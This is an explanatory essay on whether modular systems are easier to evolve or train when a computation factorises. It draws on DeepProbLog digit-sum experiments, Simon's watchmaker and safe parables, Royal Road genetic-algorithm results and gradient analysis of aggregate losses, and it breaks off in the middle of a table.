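# Why modular systems might be easier to evolve or train when a computation factorises

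## The hypothesis and its premises

A system is modular if its components fall into groups, called modules, with strong interaction inside each group and weak interaction between groups. Animals have separate hearts and livers, yeast cells regulate their genes in clusters, and engineers build computers from parts they can redesign without changing the others. A system is monolithic if it has no such division and any component may interact with any other. Nobody designed animals' bodies, so their modularity needs an explanation that a computer's does not. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, because an automatic training process sets the strengths of their connections.

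Some computations factorise, which means that mostly independent parts can carry them out and a further step can combine the results. One hypothesis is that if small parts are much easier to find by trial than large wholes, evolution or training may find a system of matching modules sooner than one in which everything interacts with everything. This is plausible, but it is easily stretched to conclusions it does not support. An earlier form of the idea is Herbert Simon's near decomposability, his term for systems whose parts interact weakly but still interact.

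### A network that adds two digits

In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained networks to give the sum of two digits shown in separate images. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training pair was labelled only with its sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 came with the number 8 and no information about which digit was which. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18.

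The image network has about 44,000 parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Each setting of those numbers gives a different candidate network, and the set of all settings is the parameter space. Training and evolution both search such a space. An evolutionary search changes some of the numbers at random, tests the resulting candidates and keeps those that score well. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, then moves them all slightly. One test of one candidate is an evaluation, the natural unit for measuring how much work a search takes. In the simplest case, the search uses an aggregate score, which is a single fitness or loss value for the whole system, with no separate value for each module.

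A person building the adder by hand would surely divide it into one part that reads the left image, another that reads the right image, and a small third part that adds the two numbers. Reading the left digit requires no knowledge of the right one.

### The hypothesis of April 2022

In April 2022, a participant in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, turned this intuition into a hypothesis. Training *n* networks of size *N*/*n* should take less computation or data than training one network of size *N*, because the parameter space grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A modular system might therefore be easier to evolve when the computation factorises, and this might explain why modularity appears wherever the right conditions regularly hold. The discussion was part of a project on which conditions select for modularity in learned systems.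 The project began at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with John Wentworth as mentor (CallumMcDougall 2022, *Selection Theorems*).

The exponential is simple enough. If each parameter can take *v* values, *N* parameters have *v* to the power *N* joint settings. Twenty on–off switches have 1,048,576. Two groups of ten switches have 1,024 settings each, so a search that could deal with the groups one after the other would face 2,048 trials at most. To get from there to the claim that evolved or trained systems will be modular, the argument needs five premises:

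1. The computation factorises.
2. The cost of a search rises steeply with the number of parameters that it has to search together.
3. A search can improve the parts independently, so that a change to one part leaves the work of the others intact.
4. The search can tell which part is good.
5. Searches find more often what is easier to find.

The second premise is plainly true of a search that tries settings blindly. It is less obvious for gradient descent, which follows a slope rather than trying every setting. People routinely train networks with billions of parameters without training time growing exponentially. The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. If the left reader of the digit adder has no connection to the right reader, adjusting the left one doesn't affect the right one, and the third premise holds. But if the only signal is that the sum was wrong, the search may still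 have no way to determine which reader to adjust.

Two members of the project replied in the thread, each pointing out a weakness. One noted that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, would still be using the original loss function, which measures only the performance of the whole network. If one module is doing very well, another is doing terribly and the answer depends on both, the loss is bad, and the optimiser may move the good module away from an optimum it cannot detect. Training a divided network is then not much like training *n* small networks. How much the overall score reveals about the quality of each part depends on how it combines the parts.

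The other reply concerned the word "easier". If a designer builds modules into the architecture, training may well become much easier, but that doesn't explain why modules appear in systems where nobody imposed them, which was the project's question. The problem is with the fifth premise. A modular adder may be quick to train once it exists, but a search that starts among monolithic networks won't necessarily reach the modular region, especially if that region is a small part of the space.

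The member who had raised the problem of the aggregate score thought that part of the intuition still held. The number of possible interactions grows with the number of parameters, and the image network's 44,000 parameters form about 968 million pairs. The member suggested that, at some size, fine-tuning all those interactions becomes so difficult that the only way to find a good solution is to set many of them to zero. If so, tiny networks should be monolithic, while organisms and very large networks should be modular. The member thought this matched observation, but researchers dispute how to measure modularity in large networks, and whether the prediction holds depends on the measure.

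### Three claims in one

"Easier" covers at least three different claims, and the digit adder shows how they differ.

The weakest form of the hypothesis is that searching for the parts separately takes less effort than searching for the whole. To test it, an experimenter could train one module to read the left digit and another to read the right, both on labelled images, and train a third to add pairs of numbers. The experimenter would then compare the total effort with that of training the whole system at once. Because the experimenter supplies both the division into parts and a score for each part, the third and fourth premises are guaranteed to hold, and the comparison tests only the first two.

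A stronger claim is that a modular system improves or adapts faster within a single search. In this case, a network with separate readers and a monolithic network both train on sums alone. The designer still supplies the division but no longer provides separate scores, so the fourth premise has to hold, at least roughly, for some other reason.

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that modularity emerges by itself. The search begins with an undivided network, or with a population in which divided and undivided designs compete, and should end with separate readers. This version requires all five premises, or a substitute for any that fails. Evidence that separate search takes little computation does not show that a system improves quickly under an aggregate score, and evidence for either claim does not show that modularity emerges.

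The experiments on digit sums are a good example of how much one can read into a result. DeepProbLog is a system that joins neural networks to logical rules written by a person. It applied one digit-reading network to each image in turn and took the addition from a rule. The network it competed with received both images together and chose among the 19 sums. A longer account of the work, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), gives the accuracy of both on new pairs:

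| Training pairs | Both images together | Digit reader plus addition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The division matters a great deal with 300 pairs but hardly at all with plenty of data. The 67.2% is an average over runs that varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The paper's explanation is that the monolithic network has to learn a decision about 100 combinations of digits, whereas the reader only has to recognise ten digits.

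These results bear on the claim about speed within a single search, since both systems learned from the sum alone. But the systems differed in several ways. DeepProbLog processed the images separately, used the same reader for both (so every pair gave that reader two images to learn from), and didn't have to learn addition. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried an intermediate design, which processed each image separately with shared parameters in its early layers but still had to learn how to add. It learned faster and became more accurate than the network that took both images together, but it was slower and less accurate than DeepProbLog. So some of the advantage came from processing the images separately with a shared reader, and some from not having to learn addition. The results are not evidence about emergence, because people chose the divisions in every design that had them.

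### Kinds of factorisation

A computation can factorise in several ways, and how well the premises hold depends on which. Here x₁ and x₂ are the two images, and g₁ and g₂ are the parts that process them.

In the easiest case, the network reports both digits separately, so the answer is the pair g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂). If the score adds up the errors in each position, a given improvement to one reader improves the score by the same amount whatever state the other reader is in. Training on this score is about as close as training on an aggregate score gets to training two small networks separately.

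When the output is a sum of parts, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), only the error in the total guides the search. Errors in the parts can cancel, so a network that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s still outputs the correct sum, 8.

When a task is a conjunction, the system succeeds only if every part is right. If the left reader is right with probability *a* and the right reader with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, the system succeeds with probability *ab*. Improving the left reader therefore raises the success rate in proportion to *b*. If *b* is close to zero, even a large improvement on the left barely changes the success rate, so the search can hardly detect it. The first objection in the thread was about such a case.

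The last kind is serial, where one part's output is the next part's input, as in g₂(g₁(x)). The digit adder reads its two digits in parallel and then adds them, so the adding step is serial. The adding part can learn little while the reading parts output noise, and any correction to the reading parts has to pass through the adding part.

Real tasks mix these kinds, and which kind applies in a search depends partly on the score. Digit addition is a sum of parts if the score measures the distance between the answer and the true total. If the score only marks answers right or wrong, it is close to a conjunction, except when two misreadings cancel.

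Serial factorisation also makes the first premise trivially true, because any computation factorises serially if the first part copies the input and the second does the whole computation. The premise therefore has to require a narrow interface, where a part passes on much less than it takes in. A digit reader meets this requirement easily, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the reader passes on one of ten values.

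The task determines the parts when the training data include every pair of digits, but it may not when they include fewer. With every pair, two images of the same digit *i* must add up to 2*i*, so a reader that processes both images has to assign the value *i* to that digit. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tests smaller sets of combinations. One of its tasks uses only the digits from 0 to 4 and four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A reader can satisfy all four by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. A score on the sums cannot distinguish these three solutions. The best systems in the comparison recognised 41% of the digits correctly.

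Adding the sum 0+2=2 leaves only the intended reading. NeurASP then rose to 97%, and the method Takemura and Inoue propose rose to 68%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%, even when they added more sums. A training method can therefore fail to find the correct set of parts even when a task has only one.

### Three hard cases

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. As a computation it factorises beautifully. Cut the string into blocks, let one module find the parity of each block, and combine the answers; every module passes on a single bit, and no interface could be narrower. The score is another matter. If *n* modules are right with probabilities a₁ to aₙ, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

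½ + ½ (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) … (2aₙ − 1).

A module that guesses has a = ½, which makes the product zero, so the system is right half the time even if all the other modules are perfect. Ten modules that are each right 60% of the time give a system that is right 50.000005% of the time. The first premise holds fully, but the fourth fails almost completely at the beginning of the search, when it is needed.

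Training can fail even when the label is the parity of only two bits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* reports an experiment in which two networks looked at an image of two coins, and the label stated only whether the coins showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 11 found the expected solution, 33 found one that fitted the labels but exchanged heads with tails or exchanged the coins between the networks, and 56 found no satisfactory solution. Adding ten examples that also named the side of one coin raised the share of runs that found the expected solution to 92%. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with parity, since each network also had to learn which coin to look at.

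A computation can factorise into simpler parts than a human designer would probably build. Takemura and Inoue trained systems on the sum of two digits modulo *k*, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by *k*. When *k* = 2, the label shows only whether the two digits have the same parity. Two classifiers that identify the exact digits would solve the task, but so would two that only tell odd digits from even ones, even if both swapped the labels "odd" and "even".

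Tasks that share a subroutine are another awkward case. Suppose a network must output both the sum and the product of its two digits. One might divide it into a module for sums and a module for products, each with its own digit readers. If reading takes *R* parameters and each arithmetic step takes *A*, this design needs 2*R* + 2*A* parameters, while two arithmetic modules with a shared reader need only *R* + 2*A*. Reading takes far more parameters than arithmetic, so sharing saves nearly half the total. But the two outputs are then no longer independent, because any change to the shared reader affects both. The computation can therefore be said to "factorise" in two different ways, by output into sums and products, or by function into reading and arithmetic.

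Sharing a component does help when the component is good. DeepProbLog's digit reader, trained on single-digit sums, was reused without further training in a program that adds two-digit numbers. It got 93.4% of the sums right, compared with 95.2% for a reader trained on 15,000 examples of the new task. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* treats this difference as insignificant.

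Then there are functions that factorise only after someone rotates their inputs. The product x₁x₂ looks like a pure interaction, since the effect of each input depends entirely on the other. But

x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²,

so in terms of the sum and the difference of the inputs, which are the old coordinates turned by 45 degrees up to scale, it is a sum of two independent parts. One can do the reverse to the digit adder. Replace the two images by their pixel-by-pixel sum and their pixel-by-pixel difference. No information is lost, and the underlying computation is the same, but every input now carries traces of both digits, and a network with one module per input has its division in the wrong place.

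Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, build this possibility into their definition of a modular task. Their target function is a sum of *k* modules,

y(x) = (1/√k) [ y₁(U₁ᵀx) + … + yₖ(Uₖᵀx) ],

where each matrix U picks out a few directions in the space of inputs and its module receives only those. The directions need not line up with the individual inputs. Boopathy and colleagues point to earlier findings that a modular architecture is often not enough in practice, and they devised a separate learning rule to line up a network's modules with those of the task. The first premise is therefore relative to a choice of coordinates. A search that doesn't have the right coordinates must find them before it can save anything, and any honest account of the saving has to include that cost.

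### Modular connections and modular work

So far "module" has meant a part that does a job, but most measurements of modularity are based on the pattern of connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish the two. Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups and sparse between them, while functional modularity means that different parts of the system carry out different sub-computations.

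The usual structural measure is the modularity score Q. It is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share that one would expect by chance. For a network with *L* connections,

Q = the sum over all groups s of [ Lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ],

where Lₛ is the number of connections inside group s, and dₛ is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is the share that would fall inside the group if one cut every connection and rejoined the ends at random. To score a network rather than one particular grouping of it, researchers look for the grouping with the highest Q.

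A network of six nodes in two triangles, joined by one connection, has seven connections in total. If each triangle is a group, each group contains three connections and has seven of the fourteen connection ends. It therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Q falls to about 0.12 if the node at one end of the joining connection moves into the other group, and to zero if all six nodes form one group. The maximum Q for *g* groups of equal size is 1 − 1/*g*, so a network in two equal halves can never exceed 0.5, and 0.36 is quite high.

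A network can have a score at that level with almost no division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely connected groups of 100 neurons and showed each group one MNIST digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity. Each group could specialise in its own digit and send the other a single bit. They fixed the fraction *p* of possible connections between the groups, which also fixes the structural score at Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p). After training, they measured specialisation by retraining a small readout to see which digit each group could identify, searching for the weights that mattered for each digit, and checking how far a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed.

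Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation at Q = 0.35, about the score of the two triangles. By the formula, *p* is then about 0.18, which gives some 1,800 connections in each direction where one bit of traffic would have been enough. Two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups remained. Their later study, with groups of 25 neurons, again found only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4. These are toy networks, and both halves had the same kind of job, so either half could easily have learned to do some of the other's work, but the results are enough to show that a high Q does not imply separate functions.

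The reverse inference is no safer. Q counts connections, including pairs whose effects always cancel, so a densely wired network may still divide its work cleanly. The 2022 hypothesis predicts modules that match the parts of the computation. If Q rises in a digit adder that starts undivided, that does not by itself show that one group of neurons reads the left digit and another the right.

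## How much a factorisation saves a blind search

The saving behind the 2022 hypothesis is easiest to calculate for a blind search, which tries candidates one at a time and where the only feedback is whether each one works. Nobody trains a network this way, but the calculation is exact and shows which assumptions the saving depends on.

### Counting the settings

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. That makes 100 to the power 10 combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will try about half of them on average, or 50 billion billion, before the safe opens. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set one dial and then move on to the next. This takes about 50 tries per dial, or about 500 in total.

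By the same reasoning, searching *N* on–off parameters in *n* equal blocks takes at most *n* × 2^(N/n) trials instead of 2^N. For 64 parameters in eight blocks, that is 8 × 256 = 2,048 trials instead of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million trials per second, searching block by block takes about two milliseconds, and trying every joint setting takes about 585,000 years.

| Blocks | Parameters per block | Trials at most |
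|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 32 | 8.6 billion |
| 4 | 16 | 262,144 |
| 8 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 16 | 4 | 256 |
| 32 | 2 | 128 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few divisions. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of blocks but exponentially with the size of a block, so it depends almost entirely on the largest block. One block of 32 parameters and four blocks of eight would need 4,294,967,296 + 1,024 trials. A computation with one large part that cannot be divided further therefore gains much less than the number of its parts suggests.

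Simon's burglar has two advantages. He can see that the dials are separate, so he knows where to divide the problem, and each click confirms one dial whatever the state of the others. Without the clicks, he would be back to 50 billion billion tries, even though the dials are still separate. Knowing the division also saves a lot of searching. There are about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to divide 64 parameters into eight blocks of eight, far more than the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings, so a search that had to guess the division blindly would do better to guess the settings directly.

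### The share of settings that work

The count above assumes that each block has exactly one right setting, which is not true of neural networks. Suppose a working system gains ten switches that have no effect. The parameter space and the number of working settings both grow by a factor of 1,024, so a blind search takes as long as before. Exponential growth of the parameter space, the reason given in the 2022 hypothesis, therefore doesn't make a search slow by itself.

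What matters is the share of settings that work. If a random setting works with probability *p*, a search that draws settings at random needs 1/*p* draws on average. Suppose that a random setting of module *i* works with probability pᵢ, that the draws for different modules are independent, and that the whole system works only when every module does. Then a joint search needs on average

1 / (p₁ p₂ … pₙ)

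draws, and separate searches need

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ.

With eight modules and every pᵢ equal to 1/256, these formulas again give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 2,048. These figures are now averages rather than maxima, because random draws can repeat a setting.

The difference between a product and a sum is only dramatic when the parts are individually hard to find. If half of the settings of each of the eight modules work, joint search needs 256 draws and separate search 16. If 90% work, joint search needs 2.3 draws and separate search 8.9, so dividing the problem makes things worse. With two modules, separate search needs fewer evaluations only if p₁ + p₂ is less than 1. (This charges as much for testing one module as for testing the whole system. If the price of a test is proportional to the size of the thing tested, separate search never costs more.)

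Researchers can estimate *p* in small networks with a method called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits all its training data. The average number of draws gives the estimate. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares such estimates with a baseline, the probability that a random function fits *n* training examples, which is 1/2^n when there are two possible labels. This baseline doesn't depend on the number of weights. Every setting of a network's weights produces exactly one of the 2^n possible labellings of the examples, so the average share of settings per labelling is always 1/2^n.

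Two modules that must each fit ten examples with arbitrary labels therefore have *p* = 1/1,024 each, on average. Searching for both jointly takes about a million draws, while searching for them separately takes about 2,048 in total. These figures are the same as for twenty on–off switches in two groups, although each module could have thousands of weights. Simple tasks may take far fewer draws. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites evidence that networks with random weights compute very simple functions, so a simple target probably has a higher *p* than average.

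*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) analyses a stricter test than fitting the training examples, the probability that a random network also matches a target network on new inputs. When *p* is very small, drawing networks until one succeeds would take too long, so researchers have to estimate *p* indirectly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) did this for networks whose weights take only two values, by estimating how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Such estimates for a whole network and for each of its modules would show how much a particular factorisation saves a blind search.

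The product formula can also overestimate how many draws joint search needs, because errors in different modules sometimes cancel. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of 64 bits, and each of eight modules has one setting in 256 that computes the parity of its block and one that computes the opposite. The final answer is right whenever an even number of modules are inverted, so 128 combinations work instead of one. Joint search then needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ draws, which is still impractical. With a few easy modules, however, such cancellation could remove much of the advantage of separate search.

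### The Royal Road

Practical searches are rarely blind, because they keep most of what they have and change a little of it. In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, John Holland and Stephanie Forrest designed the Royal Road functions, a family of test problems for such searches. In the simplest, called R1, a candidate is a string of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. It earns eight points for each block that is all ones and nothing for any other block, even one with seven ones. The search receives only the total score.

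They expected R1 to suit genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, copies high scorers more often than low scorers, and occasionally flips a bit. It also performs crossover, which cuts two strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. According to Holland's building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work well when crossover can assemble good short pieces from different strings, and R1 consists entirely of such pieces.

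In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with random-mutation hill climbing, which keeps a single string, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and undoes the flip only if the score falls. Over 200 runs of each, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the string of 64 ones, while the hill climber needed 6,179.

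The hill climber's time follows from a short calculation, starting with one block. As long as the block is unfinished, no flip inside it changes the score, so the climber accepts them all and the block wanders at random. Let T_d be the average number of flips it takes to get from *d* zeros to *d* − 1. A flip hits one of the *d* zeros with probability *d*/8 and otherwise creates another zero, which gives

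T_d = (8 + (8 − d) T_(d+1)) / d, with T₈ = 1.

Solving from eight zeros down gives a T₂ of about 35 and a T₁ of 255. The last zero takes so long because, with one zero left, seven of the eight possible flips lead away from the goal. Averaged over random starting blocks, the total is 301.2 flips, which matches the figure Mitchell and colleagues give. Drawing a fresh random block each time would take 256 draws on average, so the walk is slightly slower.

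With eight blocks, each gets only an eighth of the flips, but any of them may be the first to finish, so the first completed block still takes about 301 evaluations. After that, some flips are wasted on finished blocks, where they lower the score and the climber undoes them. When *j* blocks are unfinished, the next one takes about 301.2 × 8/*j* evaluations. The last block alone takes 2,410, and the sum is

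301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

which is close to the measured 6,179.

Accepting flips that leave the score unchanged is essential. Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* describes two other hill climbers, which move only when the score rises. One tests every single-bit change and takes the best, while the other takes the first improvement it finds. From most strings no single flip completes a block, so both get stuck and must restart from a new random string. Neither found the optimum within 256,000 evaluations.

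The successful climber isn't told where the blocks are and receives only a total score, yet it needs only about three times the 2,048 evaluations of a blind search that is given the blocks. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but R1 is a very favourable case because its score is a sum with a separate term for each block, like a score that marks each of the adder's two digits separately. If only the complete string earned points, the climber would have to search among all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings with no guidance from the score. R1 also doesn't compare modular systems with monolithic ones, because every candidate is the same kind of string and only the score is divided into blocks.

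### Why the genetic algorithm lost

Mitchell and colleagues calculated how fast a genetic algorithm could be if it worked exactly as the building-block hypothesis describes. Their idealised version draws a new random string at every step and saves any finished block that it doesn't yet have. Each of the eight blocks has a 1 in 256 chance of appearing in any given draw, so the expected time to find them all is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 696 evaluations. With *n* blocks, this is roughly *n* times faster than the hill climber, which tests a change to only one block at a time. But the method is impractical because it needs a test for finished blocks, and anyone who could program that test would already know the answer.

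The actual genetic algorithm falls far short of this, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its third block. Its score rises, and selection soon fills the population with copies of it. Any zeros in its fourth block are copied too, so they become common although they contribute nothing. Crossover can't repair them if nearly every string has zeros in the same places. The effect is worst near the finished block, because a cut seldom separates neighbouring bits.

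Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, tried to measure how much hitchhiking slows a genetic algorithm. They built a model of the algorithm that randomises the bits of unfinished blocks in every generation, so that no bad bit can spread. With a population of 128 strings, the model needed 18,432 evaluations, while a real genetic algorithm with the same settings needed 64,490. Hitchhiking therefore explains most of the gap between the genetic algorithm and the hill climber, but the model still needs three times as many evaluations as the hill climber. When they also removed the effects of chance in a small population, the model needed only 3,896 evaluations, fewer than the hill climber.

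A real genetic algorithm can approach that ideal only with a much larger population, and every member must be evaluated in each generation. The best compromise Howard and Sheppard found, a population of about 500, needed 33,041 evaluations. They concluded that the main problem is the computation needed to maintain a population when a computer tests its members one after another. In nature, members live or die at the same time, so generations may be a fairer measure than evaluations. By that measure, 64,490 evaluations with 128 strings are only about 500 generations.

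Ochoa, Lutton and Burke, in *The Cooperative Royal Road*, removed hitchhiking between blocks by giving each block its own population. To test a block, they inserted it into a string made of the current best blocks from the other populations and scored the complete string. This halved the average number of evaluations on R1, from 22,780 to 11,410. (Their ordinary genetic algorithm was faster than Mitchell's because it used different settings.) On strings of 128 and 256 bits, populations that handled two blocks each did better than populations that handled one. Building the block boundaries into this search therefore saves a factor of about two on R1, whereas awarding points for each finished block reduces the search from 10¹⁹ evaluations to thousands.

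A genetic algorithm sometimes does better than hill climbing. Mitchell and colleagues also tried a 128-bit function with 16 blocks, on which the score rose only slightly at each new stage, so that no single string could take over the population as quickly. The genetic algorithm completed four neighbouring blocks about twice as often as the hill climber, although neither completed eight within a million evaluations. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes a function that Jansen and Wegener later constructed, on which crossover provably reduces the search time from exponential to polynomial. The search is drawn towards strings with an unbroken run of ones two-thirds as long as the string. Mutation alone then has to fix the remaining third in one jump, but crossover can join a run at the front of one string to a run at the back of another.

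### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for modular systems is that they lose less unfinished work when interrupted. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. He completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the probability of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added.

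The true figure is about half of that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer-systems course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation was wrong and gives a correct one based on an analysis by Tom Leighton. Let S_m be the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of *m* parts when the probability of interruption is *p*. The watchmaker needs S_(m−1) steps to reach the last part and one more to add it. This succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise he starts again from nothing. So S_m = (S_(m−1) + 1)/(1 − p), and since S₀ = 0,

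S_m = ((1 − p)^(−m) − 1) / p.

For Tempus, with *m* = 1,000, this is 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.57 steps per assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is 1,973 times as fast.

Simon correctly estimated that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts as Hora per finished assembly, and that Tempus loses about 100 parts to an interruption and Hora about five. But he mistakenly counted every attempt by Hora as five parts of work. Nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so Hora's average attempt takes about 9.6 steps.

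A bigger reason for caution is that the result depends heavily on the rate of interruptions:

| Probability of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

Without interruptions, Hora is the slower of the two, because putting his subassemblies together adds 110 steps. The two are equally fast at about one interruption per 5,000 parts. The modular design always requires extra steps, so it saves time only when unfinished work is lost often enough.

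Simon said that nobody should take the numbers seriously as estimates for biology. He explained that the saving is so much larger for the safe than for the watches because the burglar has to find the right combination by chance, whereas the parts of a watch arrive in the right order. Neither watchmaker is searching, since both know how to make a watch. Simon thought that the watch example gives far too low an estimate of the saving in evolution, and that the safe example may give too high an one because it treats all arrangements as equally probable.

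In Simon's biological version of the parable, parts come together by chance and separate again unless they have reached a stable form. Stable forms serve the same purpose as the clicks and the points for finished blocks, because they preserve a part before the whole exists. Complex systems can evolve much faster when stable forms are available, and Simon used this to explain why hierarchies, systems built from subsystems that have subsystems of their own, are so common in nature. Among the possible complex forms, he wrote, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve."

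That is a claim about emergence, and the arithmetic supports it only if suitable stable parts already exist. Hora deliberately designed his watches to have such parts, and the parable includes no process that would turn a watch like Tempus's into one like Hora's.

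## What a search can learn when only the whole is scored

Simon's burglar hears a click when each dial is set correctly, and R1 awards points for each finished block. A search that receives only an aggregate score may get no such feedback on individual parts. The main objection to the 2022 hypothesis was that the optimiser may then spoil a good module because another is poor.

Depending on how the parts combine, the optimiser may push module three in the wrong direction, stop improving it, or do neither.

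### One number or one derivative per parameter

An evolutionary search receives one score per candidate. Suppose it changes all *n* modules at once, the effects on the score add up, and each effect is random with typical size σ. The total change then has typical size σ√n, so its correlation with the effect of any one module is only 1/√n, or 0.1 for a hundred modules. The search will often discard a good change to one module because it came with bad changes to others. The hill climber on R1 avoids this by flipping one bit at a time, but testing a change to each of the image network's 44,000 parameters separately would take 44,000 evaluations.

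Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients in neural networks, provides far more information. One forward and one backward pass through the network give every parameter its own derivative, the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter moved. The optimiser therefore has separate information about module three, even though the loss is a single number. But the derivatives describe module three's effect on the whole with the other modules as they currently are, so they don't measure how good module three is.

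### Four ways to combine the parts

If the network outputs each part's answer separately, the loss is a sum L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ, and a parameter of module three affects only L₃. The derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter is the same as if module three were trained alone. Once module three reaches its optimum, the derivative is zero, however badly module five performs, so the objection fails completely.

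The second case is a sum of parts with a squared-error loss. Let eᵢ be the error of part *i* and μᵢ its average over all examples. The expected loss is

E[(e₁ + … + eₙ)²] = the sum of all E[eᵢ²] + the sum over all pairs i ≠ j of E[eᵢeⱼ].

If the parts have independent inputs, like two randomly chosen digit images, then E[eᵢeⱼ] = μᵢμⱼ and the loss becomes

Var(e₁) + … + Var(eₙ) + (μ₁ + … + μₙ)².

Each variance depends on only one module, so the modules affect one another only through their mean errors. Suppose module three is perfect and module five's answers are 2 too high on average. Gradient descent removes the total bias, whichever module it came from. If both modules can shift their outputs equally fast, module five ends up 1 too high and module three 1 too low. Module three is no longer perfect, but it is off only by a constant, and the sums are now right. The shift does harm only if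 somebody reuses module three elsewhere. If module five's errors average zero, they don't move module three on average, however large they are.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and on any single example, module five's error enters module three's derivative in full. So even a perfect module keeps jittering around its optimum as long as another module is poor. If *n* modules make unbiased errors of similar size, the gradient noise has roughly *n* times the variance it would have if each module trained alone.

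Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured a similar effect on an artificial investment task. Each news item bears on one of *k* stocks, and the others move at random. One network learned from the gain on its whole portfolio, the other from a label naming the right stock. Both had the same expected gradient, but at the start of training the portfolio signal had about *k* times the variance. For large *k*, the network trained on portfolio gain could not catch up in reasonable time. Still, an increase in variance proportional to *k* is much smaller than an exponential one.

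This changes if the parts share inputs, because their errors may then be correlated, and one module can lower the loss by cancelling another's errors instead of computing its own part correctly.

When the whole succeeds only if every module does, the derivative of its success rate with respect to a parameter of module *i* is the derivative of that module's own success rate, sᵢ, multiplied by the success rates of all the other modules. If there are four other modules and each succeeds half the time, their success rates multiply to 1/16. This product is never negative, so it can weaken the signal to module *i* but cannot reverse it.

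What a learner can learn from a score for the whole depends largely on whether it can calculate the probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a network that gives a probability for each part and trains on −log(s₁s₂…sₙ) has a separate loss for each part, as in the first case. A learner that only sees whether each attempt succeeds has to wait for successes, and if each of five parts works half the time, it succeeds on average once in 32 attempts. Evolution lies somewhere between the two. If each part multiplies the number of offspring, a 10% improvement in one part brings 10% more offspring however well the others work, but when nearly every candidate fails, chance can easily outweigh that advantage.

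The last case is the parity of the parts' outputs. By the earlier parity formula, improving module *i* changes the system's accuracy in proportion to the product of (2aⱼ − 1) over the other modules, where aⱼ is the probability that module *j* is right. The table gives this multiplier for four other modules of equal accuracy.

| Accuracy of each of the four others | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
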